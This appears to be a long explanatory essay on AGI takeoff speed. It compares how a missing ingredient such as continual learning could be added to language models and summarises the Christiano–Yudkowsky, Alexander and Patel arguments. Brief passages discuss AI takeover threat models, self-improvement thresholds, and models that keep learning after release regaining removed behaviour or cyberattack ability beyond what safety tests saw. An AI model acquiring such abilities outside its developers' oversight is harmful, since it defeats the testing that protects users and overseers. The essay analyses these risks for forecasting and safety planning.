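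A threshold could exist because AI's speed is limited while a person has to supervise the work. Suppose a project takes an expert 100 hours, and AI works ten times as fast but needs a person to do 10 of those hours. The project then takes 10 + 9 = 19 hours. Without the person it takes 10, so it goes only about twice as fast. If AI worked 100 times as fast, removing the person would cut the time from 10.9 hours to one. The faster AI is, the greater the speedup from removing the person. But the human share could also shrink in steps. If it fell from 10 hours to five, then two, then zero, the project would take 10.9 hours, then about six, then about three, then one, and most of the time would be saved before the last step.

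The evidence from 2026 suggests the truth is probably between the two extremes, which would make the final jump real but smaller than Tyre expects. AI with poor learning would be nearly useless under the strict threshold rule, but agents already complete long programming jobs and speed up research at Anthropic. The geometric mean already makes the toy model worth more than two experts, while the best models still fall short of an employee in Epoch AI's test of real work.

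It could also come sooner than the table suggests. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the probability that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%. Automated researchers could shorten six-month doublings to three months or less.

### Days to weeks for a bolt-on

The quickest way to add an ability is to change only the software around the model. New harnesses raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores this way. A rival with a comparable model could copy such software within days of reading how it works.

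*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post, argues that this approach could provide most of what people want from learning on the job. After each task, the model writes short notes that stay in its input, along with longer documentation that it can look up. The post roughly calculates that if a model has an input limit of a million tokens and a task needs half of that, ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of notes each would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes, compress them and carry on.

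The post also proposes a way to train for this. A model finishes a task and writes notes, a fresh copy attempts more tasks with those notes, and the reward depends on how well both do, with a penalty for long notes. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first, but some would be unrelated, so the model learns when to ignore its notes. The author hadn't tested this, but it needs no new architecture and would fit into the reinforcement learning that companies already do.

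Changing the weights of an existing model takes longer, but often only days. DeepSeek turned its base model, DeepSeek-V3, into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first tried the method on a model with 30 billion weights. It then trained a preliminary version, R1-Zero, for about 198 hours and R1 itself for about 80 hours, both on 512 chips. Together the two runs took less than 12 days. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) dates the release of V3 to late December 2024 and that of R1 to 20 January 2025, less than a month later.

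Smaller models cost far less to train. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that one project, DeepScaleR, improved the reasoning of a small model derived from R1 for about $4,500. *Glasseek* (October 2026) describes training a model with 9 billion weights to answer questions by searching. The training took about 15 hours on 16 chips, followed by 48 hours of reinforcement learning on 32 chips.

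*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things the model can already do rather than teaching it new ones. If so, these projects were cheap because the pretrained models already had unused reasoning ability (an overhang). Adding an ability with no basis in the pretrained model might cost much more, so these figures are probably a lower limit on the cost of adding an ingredient to an existing model.

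A memory module is harder to add than reasoning, because it changes the network's design. To put multi-speed blocks into trained Llama models, Behrouz and colleagues continued pretraining on about 0.1% as many tokens as Meta had used for the 8-billion-weight model (roughly 15 trillion). They used different tests for the models they trained from scratch, so the paper doesn't show whether a converted model learns as well as one that had the blocks from the beginning.

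### Months for a new model

Developers who have to train a new model from scratch need to run trials first. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the mixture of text for pretraining, used thousands of tiny models with 30 million to 100 million weights. The smallest took 0.2 GPU-hours each (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour). A model with a billion weights took 233 GPU-hours, and one with 4 billion took about 1,700, or a little over two days on 32 chips. The whole project used about 51,000 GPU-hours. Trials of a new architecture would probably need much more computing, because *LinMix* investigated a single question about data and didn't go beyond 4 billion weights.

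The next step is the main run, which took the Allen Institute for AI about 56 days for a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,024 chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took the other nine, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The team was following its best existing recipe, and it warns that substantial new research ideas could make the process much longer. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, took 55 days on 2,048 chips and cost an estimated $5.6 million, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models.

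These are the costs of the two routes together. The estimates for R1 and Glasseek assume $2 per GPU-hour, the price that the Olmo team used:

| Project | Date | Route | Training time | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 2025 | Bolt-on | | 3,800 | $4,500 |
| Glasseek | October 2026 | Bolt-on | 2.6 days | 1,776 | about $3,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Bolt-on | 11.6 days | about 147,000 | about $295,000 |
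| Olmo 3, 32 billion weights | Late 2025 | New model | 56 days | about 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | New model | 55 days | about 2.7 million | $5.6 million |

The fairest comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which are the same size. Adding reasoning took about a fifth of the time and about a twentieth of the computation needed to train the base model. The figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and most of the earlier research. They also come from open projects, and the leading companies' runs are much larger.

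A company with more chips could train a new model faster. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.7 million GPU-hours, which would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about 27 hours if the work divided perfectly. The work wouldn't divide perfectly, but such a cluster could probably train a model like V3 in days. A new design would therefore give months of warning only if it needed a training run close to the largest the company can manage.

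The same ingredient can sometimes be added to an existing model or built into a new one. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that keeps training on the text it is reading, adjusting the last quarter of its layers after every 1,000 tokens or so. For this to work well, pretraining has to find starting weights that learn quickly, which requires training through these updates. That made pretraining 3.4 times slower on inputs of 8,000 tokens, and most pretraining uses inputs about this short. With the same slowdown, Olmo 3's 47 days of pretraining would become about 160.

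Tandon and colleagues think developers could avoid most of the extra training time by starting from an ordinary trained transformer, so that the slow stage would be only a small part of training. They left this for future work, and their largest model had 3 billion weights. If the shortcut works for full-size models, developers could add the method to an existing model, which could take weeks. If it doesn't, a company would need a longer pretraining run than usual to use the method, unless it found a faster way to do the calculations.

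### Who would get a lead, and who would get a warning

Adding the ingredient to an existing model gives outsiders very little warning. DeepSeek used 512 chips for R1, about half a percent of the more than 100,000 that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra. Nobody watching data centres or electricity use would notice a run that small inside a large company. A full retraining run is much easier to notice, at least for staff and chip suppliers.

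A bolt-on would, however, give its developer a shorter lead. A rival with a good base model can copy one within weeks once it knows the method, and it may work out the method by itself. DeepSeek took only four months to match o1. If the ingredient requires a new model, a rival with the complete recipe would still need a couple of months of computing and a large enough cluster. Full retraining therefore favours one leading developer, or the few that can afford it. Even a four-month lead would be ample if the jump took days, as Tyre fears.

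The number of possible competitors also depends on the route. Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the missing abilities would be like pretraining, where each improvement costs ten times as much, or like reasoning, which university groups could add to an existing model for under $5,000. DeepScaleR shows that under $5,000 is realistic for a small model. If the last ingredient were that cheap, anyone with a strong open model could add it, and a company couldn't keep control of it for long.

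Even a cheap ingredient may take a while to affect customers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, another forum post, makes much the same case as Tyre for continual learning, and suggests that methods for storing new learning in the weights may be closer to practical use than people assume. It also explains that these methods would be expensive to offer, because one chip can serve many users at once only efficiently when they share the same weights. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a company would need another full copy for every customer whose weights had all changed. The post therefore predicts that developers will begin with updates that many users share, or with large companies that can afford their own version.

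This obstacle is much smaller inside an AI company. Thousands of research agents working on one project could share a single set of weights and learn from one another's experience. The ingredient's largest early effect might therefore be on AI research at the company that found it, where outsiders would be least able to see it.

Safety tests also provide less warning about a model that keeps learning after release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that training during use could give a model new abilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack. It could also bring back behaviour the developer had removed.

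### Which route each ingredient would probably take

Some ingredients already have working bolt-on versions, while others would require giving up most of the current recipe.

| Ingredient | Likely route | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning on the job through notes | Bolt-on | Newer models already take better notes, and reinforcement learning can train for this |
| Learning on the job through weights | Bolt-on first, perhaps a new design later | Adapters and multi-speed blocks fit into trained models, though only small ones so far |
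| Inventing a method for a new problem | Bolt-on | Reinforcement learning and better harnesses provided much of what the ARC tests measure |
| A model of the physical world | A separate model connected to an LLM | Developers have already connected a JEPA to an LLM, but it needs its own training data |
| Better generalisation | Probably a new model | It concerns how training turns examples into skills |
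| Original ideas | Unknown | Hassabis has proposed a test but no method |
| Sutton's continual learner | A new model | Javed thinks a network has to learn how to learn from the start |
| Byrnes's brain-like algorithm | A new model, possibly a small one | It wouldn't begin by imitating human text |

The two forms of learning on the job fit Tyre's argument best. Developers can probably add them to models that already know a great deal, which would release an overhang. But each improvement in learning through notes uses up some of that overhang, so learning through weights might add fairly little by the time it works well. A sudden jump is more likely if learning through notes stops improving and a method for changing weights then succeeds.

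World models would probably arrive more slowly, because somebody has to collect the robot data first. They would mainly add physical skills, which a research agent working on a computer doesn't need.

Training a new model doesn't necessarily eliminate the overhang. If a new design can still learn from text, developers can train it on the same data as the old model, and perhaps on material the old model writes. The new model would then have most of the old one's knowledge along with the new ingredient, after a couple of months rather than a couple of weeks. Sutskever's undisclosed ingredient might work this way, although listing it under new models in the table is a guess. A change to reinforcement learning that made skills carry over more widely could also be added to an existing model.

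Tyre's argument doesn't apply to an algorithm that gains little from human text, such as the one Byrnes expects, but it could apply to Sutton's programme. If Oak Lab's learner can pretrain on human text and keep learning afterwards, it would start with much of an LLM's knowledge.

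## Scott Alexander and the slow-takeoff reading

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will never become AGI. He argues that a new paradigm could still arrive within a few years, and that AI would then keep improving at about the same speed as before. Tyre and Byrnes, by contrast, expect a missing ingredient to cause a jump.

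### How long the next breakthrough might take

Alexander first asks how much AGI and LLMs would have in common. He thinks AGI will be a neural network, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. The sceptics he has in mind, LeCun and Marcus, think the field went wrong with the transformer. So he asks how long it will take to find another advance as big as the transformer or, at worst, deep learning.

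He estimates this with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably continue for about as long as it already has. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay on Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a geyser that last erupted ten minutes ago, which will probably erupt within the hour, and one that last erupted 100,000 years ago, which almost certainly won't.

The formula follows from one assumption, that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. The share of the gap that has already passed, X, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If t₀ years have passed, the whole gap is t₀ ÷ X years long. The remaining wait is longer than t years if t₀ ÷ X is more than t₀ + t, which is the same as X being less than t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). So:

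chance of waiting longer than t = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

Under this formula, the median wait is t₀, the time already elapsed. There is a 25% chance that the breakthrough comes within a third of t₀, and a 25% chance that it takes more than three times t₀. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an advance like it is nine years, with a 25% chance of waiting less than three years and a 25% chance of waiting more than 27. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of a little over five.

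### Testing the timing argument

Alexander's list of landmarks runs from the neural networks of the 1950s to the long reasoning of 2024. Starting the clock at different entries gives very different forecasts:

| Last comparable advance | Years elapsed by 2026 (median wait) | 25th percentile | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 56% |
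| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 36% |
| Deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 24% |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 8% |

The figures change little if a date moves by a couple of years. Dating the start of deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, for example, gives 14 years and just under five. The choice of row affects the figures much more, and it depends on how different AGI will be from an LLM, which the sceptics and their opponents already disagree about.

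A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten objected that Alexander was doing statistics with a single data point. The physicist Carlton Caves had already made a more precise objection to the same formula, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published in 1993. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves shows that assuming we observe something at a random moment gives the formula only if we don't yet know how long it has lasted. Once we know, the forecast depends on what we believe about how long such things usually last, and the formula is right only if we know nothing about the typical timescale.

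His example is the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 hadn't won the World Series for 79 years. The formula gives a 10% chance of a win by 2005, the year the team did win. Someone who knew there were about 30 teams and assumed they were equally good would have said 26%.

Alexander reserves Lindy's law for "conditions of true ignorance", and AI research doesn't quite qualify. After the long gap between 1967 and 2010, the gaps between breakthroughs on his list are seven, five and two years. Another reader pointed out that breakthroughs are speeding up, which suggests a shorter wait than Lindy's law does. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because recent advances always seem like landmarks and some of them won't seem so important in 2060.

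The formula also implies that a breakthrough gets less likely each year it fails to appear. It puts the chance of another transformer-sized advance in the next year at one in ten now, and at about one in 17 in 2033 if none has come by then. This is odd for a field that keeps adding researchers. Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers usually offsets the growing difficulty of discoveries, and that AI research has grown unusually fast, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait. If the chance stayed at one in nine every year, there would be a 30% chance of a breakthrough within three years and a 4% chance of waiting more than 27. His short-term figure therefore doesn't depend much on the formula.

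A bigger weakness is that he estimates the wait for any advance as big as the transformer, not for the particular one that AGI needs. If only one in three such advances is the right kind, or if AGI needs two of them, the wait is longer. Even so, anyone who is sure that a new paradigm is decades away needs a reason, other than the claim that LLMs aren't enough, to think the yearly chance is far below 10%.

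### Would progress resume at the same rate?

Alexander's second argument is that new paradigms have let scaling continue after an old one stopped turning scale into results. He thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while LLMs keep improving, but will turn to the proposals they already have for one if LLMs stall. On this view, the best forecast is to extend the current trend, even for someone who expects LLMs to fail.

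The airspeed record, which he uses in the companion essay, followed this pattern for a while. When propellers reached their limit, turbojets took over, and later ramjets. But the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next kind of engine. AI companies have plenty of reason to pay, so the likelier obstacle for them is that none of the existing proposals works.

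For progress to resume at the same rate, large computers have to be ready, and the new method has to gain about as much from extra computation as LLMs do. Alexander defends the first assumption by saying that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT mostly because companies had to scale up, and "we've already scaled up". He doesn't defend the second. If the new method gains more from extra computation than LLMs do, the computers already available would turn a steady trend into a jump.

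Suppose LLMs gain ten points on some scale of capability for each tenfold increase in training computation, and stall at 100 points. A new method starts out worse but gains 25 points for each tenfold increase:

| Training computation (operations) | LLM | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 50 | 20 |
| 10²³ | 60 | 45 |
| 10²⁴ | 70 | 70 |
| 10²⁵ | 80 | 95 |
| 10²⁶ | 90 | 120 |
| 10²⁷ | 100 | 145 |

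A company that already has the computers for a run of 10²⁷ operations could go from 100 points to 145 with its first full-sized run. On the old trend, a 45-point gain would take 4.5 tenfold increases in computation, or about seven and a half years if training runs grow fourfold a year. The researchers would know something unusual was coming, because they would already have seen the steeper line in small trials, but outsiders might not.

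The size of the jump depends on how much steeper the new line is and where the two lines cross. If they cross at 10²⁷, AI carries on from where LLMs stopped, as Alexander predicts, though faster. Byrnes's estimate that ten chips would be enough implies that they cross far below that, in which case the new method would jump past the level LLMs reached.

The transformer is the best precedent, and it favours Alexander. A LessWrong commenter looked at the measured error of language models over time and found that the rate of improvement changed by less than a factor of two when transformers arrived. He estimated that a breakthrough leading to an AI takeover within a year, after eight years of little progress, would need about an eightfold change. But companies were building up their computers gradually in 2017. In the toy example, a gain of 18 points per tenfold increase, less than double the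 LLM's rate, would still take the company to 124 points at once, about four years of progress on the old trend.

### Christiano's argument

Alexander's expectation of continuity goes back to Paul Christiano, who argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That version would already transform the economy, and people would see the better one coming.

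Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in September 2021. In the second part of the debate, transcribed by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano said that big jumps become much rarer as a technology grows from an innovation that a few people work on into a heavily funded industry. The test case was Go, where programs had improved by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Christiano calculated that AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, which meant 16 years of progress at that rate in five years. After allowing for faster hardware and inflated scores, he guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of schedule.

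Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had been investing in Go, so DeepMind could make years of progress by spending more. He expected investment in AGI to reach trillions of dollars, which would leave no such easy gains. This is a good reason to expect few jumps from spending more, but it is weaker if most of the money goes to a single approach. Alexander himself says that companies won't risk new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, which would leave the alternatives underfunded, roughly as Go was before DeepMind.

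### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agreed that there is always a precursor but denied that it has to matter. In the first part of his published debate with Christiano, he said that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights needn't have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. Nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% slower than the Flyer.

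Yudkowsky's sharpest example is a nuclear reactor. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. Starting from 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves none after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself will have a similar threshold. In a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander doubted the comparison because neutrons escape or get absorbed, but an AI's improvements don't decay. On his view, any AI that can keep improving itself is already above the threshold, and the only question is how quickly it improves.

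They also disagreed about how much to infer from the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains. Christiano said evolution wasn't selecting chimps for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities went unused until humans came along. He expected companies, which do select for usefulness, to find such improvements early. Alexander compared the chimps to a firm that makes brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Yudkowsky replied that such improvements evidently exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that AI developers could come across one too.

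Christiano has the stronger argument about LLMs, because companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful. But he assumes they are looking in the right place. If, as Byrnes expects, a brain-like algorithm did nothing useful until it was nearly complete, companies would have no early improvements to guide their search.

Alexander's verdict in 2022 was "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, down about four points after the debate. The only bet Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on was about how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, but this is weak evidence about takeoff because steady progress would also have reached that level.

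### Many small gains

Others who expect a slow takeoff argue from the history of technology. A LessWrong commenter pointed to the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each. They changed almost every part of the system, including the network's design and the training algorithm. The transformer combined several ideas, and the main one, attention, had improved machine translation three years earlier.

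The commenter's opponent replied that cars didn't come from breeding better horses, and that AGI will similarly come from research that is now out of favour. The commenter agreed that a new line of technology often displaces an old one, but said that performance usually stays continuous when this happens. The cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses. His opponent suggested that this is because a new technology starts out bad and people adopt it once it is marginally better than the old one. This is probably the best argument for Alexander's claim that a new paradigm would start where LLMs stop. It applies only partly to AI, because a new kind of AI could be scaled up on hardware already built for LLMs, while equipment built for horses could not have made a 1910 car 1,000 times as powerful.

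The commenter also challenged sceptics to write a test that AI couldn't pass without some crucial innovation. He said models kept passing the tests people proposed. Another participant answered that such tests have to be easy to grade, which makes them easy to train for, and suggested having models play new computer games against average people. ARC-AGI-3 did almost exactly that in 2026, and the best models passed it within about six months. The second participant's other suggestions, such as enrolling a model at a remote university to see whether it graduates by itself, remain better tests of what LLMs lack.

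### Where the two sides agree

Both sides deny that AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. Alexander's formula gives a 25% chance of the new paradigm by about 2029 or 2031, depending on how big it has to be. Yudkowsky thinks the missing piece could turn up with little notice, and in 2021 he asked Christiano whether he had a roadmap showing that AGI was 30 years away. Neither would share the confidence of *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that also says AGI won't be imminent by then. The post cites weak results on the first two ARC tests, but the best models have since nearly solved both tests.

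Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much warning there will be, which affects how people should prepare. If Christiano is right, governments and companies will have time to test AI systems somewhat below human level and learn from the results. If Yudkowsky is right, safety methods have to be ready before anyone can try them on the systems that matter. Alexander concluded in 2022 that both cases were worth preparing for.

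## What the claimants themselves expect about takeoff

Most of the people who say LLMs lack something don't expect a sudden jump when the missing part arrives, though Byrnes does. LeCun, Karpathy and Chollet reject the idea of a sudden jump, while Patel and Sutskever expect a gradual arrival that could still have dramatic effects. Hassabis and Sutton have said little that is clear about speed.

### Patel and Sutskever: gradual arrival, large effects

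In his June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of AI models once developers solve continual learning. He also expected "lots of heads up" beforehand, because companies gain from releasing innovations quickly and the first version of continual learning would be bad.

The sudden jump would come from copying. A person learns one job at a time, but copies of a model could learn many jobs and combine what they learn. If 10,000 copies worked at human speed and pooled everything perfectly, they would gather a 40-year career of experience in about a day and a half. Patel thought such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly" without better algorithms. Greenblatt replied that this might happen more slowly if learning efficiently from experience takes a lot of computation.

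By December 2025, Patel was arguing that the first company to make progress would not gain a runaway lead. He accepted that a company would win outright if it suddenly had a complete solution. But he expected rivals to work out the method by using the product, and then improve on it. He also expected diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant would see little that the others had missed.

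Patel suggested that the returns might follow a power law. If a model's error rate were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, 1,000 copies would make about half as many errors as one copy, and a million would make about a quarter as many. A company with ten times as many copies as its rival would make about 21% fewer errors, a useful but not decisive lead. The exponent is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real one.

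Patel's reassurance depends on companies releasing early versions. A company that used continual learning only for its own research would give outsiders no product to copy.

Sutskever once planned something similar. When he founded SSI in 2024, he described a "straight shot" to superintelligence, with no products before it. In his November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, because superintelligence might take a long time and because the world benefits from seeing powerful AI in use. He argued that aircraft and Linux became safer largely because people used them, found faults and fixed them. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he said that "even in the straight shot scenario, you would still do a gradual release".

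He also described copies that learn different jobs and merge their knowledge, which he thought could lead to very rapid economic growth. He found it hard to say how rapid, because an efficient AI worker would still have to deal with a large world that moves at its own speed. SSI doesn't appear to have begun that gradual release.

### Karpathy, LeCun and Chollet: no jump

In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy said he expected AI to blend into the roughly 2% annual growth that rich economies have long had. He had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because new technologies spread slowly. In his view, the intelligence explosion has been under way for decades, and AI is a further step in automation. He thought people wrongly imagine a "God in a box" that can suddenly do everything, when real systems will do some things and fail at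 others.

Patel objected that growth had jumped before, during the Industrial Revolution, and that adding billions of workers would be unlike introducing the iPhone. This is a strong objection to Karpathy's long-run forecast, but a weaker one for the first few years, while AI still needs people for part of the work. Karpathy made his forecast before coding agents improved enough to surprise him.

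LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI was "not going to be an event". He said machines would have to learn how the world works from video, remember things, reason and plan. He expected each of these to take time, and all of them together to take a decade or more. Even if the research takes many steps, as he argues, the effect could still be sudden if each ability were of little use without the others.

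In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries produce better tools for making more, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace despite using exponentially more people and money. He still held that view in September 2026.

Cotra estimates that AI gives Anthropic about ten times as much effective research labour, which about doubles its pace of progress. This fits his picture fairly well. But the number of scientists took generations to grow tenfold. If AI companies can multiply their effective research labour by ten every year or two, progress could accelerate a great deal even with steep diminishing returns.

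### Hassabis and Sutton: no clear answer on speed

Hassabis has been much clearer about when he expects AGI than about what happens next. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), he expected AGI around 2030, perhaps 2029, and called the coming year of agents "a little bit like a practice run". He saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, meaning that coding agents made engineers more productive. By October he estimated that AGI was two to three years away, though Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

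Hassabis is also undecided about whether an ingredient is missing. In *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, a Korean translation of his interview with the investor Garry Tan, he gives roughly even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas. If it doesn't, he thinks developers could get there by extending existing techniques, which he expects to be part of AGI either way.

Hassabis told a World Economic Forum podcast that in the aftermath "we would be in uncharted territory". In August 2025 he told The Guardian that the change would be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. That suggests roughly a decade of social upheaval, but it doesn't indicate how long AI would take to get from human level to far beyond it. In July 2026 he proposed an American watchdog that could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's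 Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The proposal is compatible with expecting either a fast or a slow takeoff.

Hassabis's colleagues have been more specific. A DeepMind safety paper assumed that progress would be "locally continuous", without huge jumps from one model to the next, according to Clark's summary in *Import AI 407* (2025). *From AGI to ASI*, another DeepMind paper, says the idea of a single transformative step "could be inaccurate", since progress might keep accelerating after AGI. Hassabis didn't write either paper, so they don't establish what he expects.

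Sutton expects superintelligence eventually. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that researchers will work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at human level, and that the resulting machines will hold much of the world's power. He didn't say how quickly this would happen. When Sequoia Capital's interviewers asked what would happen if everything went right at Oak Lab, he said it was "hard to imagine". He rejected the suggestion that humans would become irrelevant.

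Sutton expects developers to copy a trained agent and let each copy continue learning, which would avoid training each one from the beginning. But he and Javed expect many minds with different experiences, because no single system could learn everything in a world so much larger than itself. Sutton also warned Patel that an agent absorbing another copy's knowledge might take in something that corrupts it. If he is right, pooling what the copies learn would be slower and riskier than in Patel's account.

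### The eight claims compared

| Claimant | Missing ingredient | Bolt-on or full retraining | Expected date | Expected takeoff | Evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | Learning on the job | Unclear; in 2025 he saw no obvious way to add it to LLMs | Human level about 2030 to 2035 | Gradual arrival, then possibly explosive effects | Models improve with practice at a board game, but no test covers months of work |
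| Sutskever | Better generalisation | Undisclosed | 2030 to 2045 | Gradual release; very rapid growth possible | Models handle unfamiliar games better; SSI has published no method |
| Hassabis | Memory, physical understanding, original ideas | Mostly additions to current models | 2028 or 2029 | Large and fast social change; speed of takeoff unclear | AI has settled famous open problems, but people still choose most of them |
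| Karpathy | Continual learning, computer use and other agent skills | Mostly improvements to LLM agents | About 2035 | No jump in growth | Coding agents improved much sooner than he expected |
| LeCun | A world model | New system | 2034 or later, as of 2024 | Gradual | The best robot JEPA still fails at most pick-and-place attempts |
| Sutton | Lifelong learning from experience | New model | Early to mid-2030s for a 20-watt agent | No clear speed | Results on small networks; none on a language model |
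| Chollet | Inventing a method for a new problem | He proposed a new hybrid system | Earlier than he thought before September 2026 | No sudden explosion | The best LLMs have nearly perfect scores on his three tests |
| Byrnes | A brain-like learning algorithm | New model, possibly small | 2030 to 2050 | Superintelligence within two years of clear relevance | Nobody has found the algorithm |

The dates refer to different achievements, so they can't be ranked as AGI forecasts. For example, Sutskever's dates are for a system that learns as well as a person, and Sutton's date is for an efficient machine that might come well after the first capable one.

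The evidence about original ideas has changed most recently. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the Riemann proof, a candidate theory of quantum gravity and a proposed way to define the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice, all from ten days of November. The physics proposals matter more for Hassabis's question than another proof would, because a theory of gravity might need new physical concepts. Nobody has yet confirmed that these proposals describe nature correctly.

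### Why they disagree about the jump

Nearly all the claimants expect the first version of the new method to be weak. Javed says it is "almost impossible" for results not to get worse before they improve, and Byrnes expects a brain-like learner to look useless for years. They disagree with Patel about what happens when the new method overtakes LLMs. Patel expects it to be useful while still flawed, as in-context learning was, whereas Byrnes thinks its developers will have solved the main problems by then.

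Inheriting what LLMs know could make a jump larger, as Tyre argues. But the effect is smaller if weak versions have already used up much of the overhang. Byrnes expects a jump without any inheritance.

The amount of computation needed affects both the speed of takeoff and who can take part. Byrnes's ten chips would let thousands of groups take part, whereas Greenblatt's large cluster would leave less room for a rapid increase in scale. Patel thinks companies can't keep increasing training computation fourfold a year beyond 2030, so he expects the chance of AGI in any one year to fall after that. But by the late 2030s an enormous stock of chips would already exist, so an ingredient that arrived then and needed only a small part of them could cause a larger jump than it would today.

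Patel expects several companies to have the missing ingredient at nearly the same time because staff move, rumours spread and rivals study each other's products. In 2026, Google nearly matched OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score in about six weeks, which supports his view.

Karpathy and Sutskever expect the physical world and the economy to slow takeoff down, and Patel mostly doesn't. Some people argue that new technologies take decades to spread, and Patel quotes Byrnes's reply that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and AGI could do whatever they do. This is persuasive for office work, but AGI would need robots for physical work, and someone would have to build the factories to make them.

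A reply under Patel's December essay makes a similar distinction between jobs that many AI copies can learn in parallel and jobs that they can't. If AI needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, 20,000 copies working together could still learn it 20 times as fast. But the commenter noted that nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars. AI research is closer to office work than to war, so a takeoff in AI research could be much faster than the resulting changes in construction or medicine.

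### Interests and arguments

Sutskever, LeCun, Sutton and Chollet each founded a company around the ingredient they say is missing. None of the four predicts a sudden jump, though one might expect founders to promise the biggest ones. Byrnes does predict a sudden jump, and he hopes nobody finds the ingredient he has in mind. Eight people are too few to establish a pattern. LeCun and Chollet rejected a sudden jump before they founded their companies, so the companies can't be the original reason for their views.

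Their interests bear more directly on the claim that LLMs will fall short. Investors have little reason to give AMI Labs a billion dollars if LLMs are enough. Hassabis has the opposite interest, because Google sells LLMs and benefits if people believe that current techniques will be part of AGI. These interests are reasons to check the claims against tests the claimants don't control, but they don't show that any of the claims is false. For example, Sutskever's move towards gradual release would suit a company that needs revenue, but that doesn't make the argument from aircraft safety any better or worse.

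People who write about AI safety sometimes draw a more alarming conclusion than the claimants. Patel says continual learning is missing and expects a series of improving versions, while Tyre starts from a similar gap and imagines a system that is superhuman from its first day. But safety writers disagree with one another. Greenblatt gave only about a 10% chance to a breakthrough that leads to very powerful AI within about a month, and Christiano thinks a slow takeoff is more likely than a fast one.

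They differ partly because they are answering different questions. Patel gives the outcome he considers most likely, whereas someone planning for a disaster also has to consider outcomes with a 10% chance. Greenblatt's 10% is compatible with Patel's forecast and would still justify preparing for a jump. People who already think a jump is likely may also be more inclined to work on AI safety, so the number of safety writers who expect one isn't independent evidence that it will happen.
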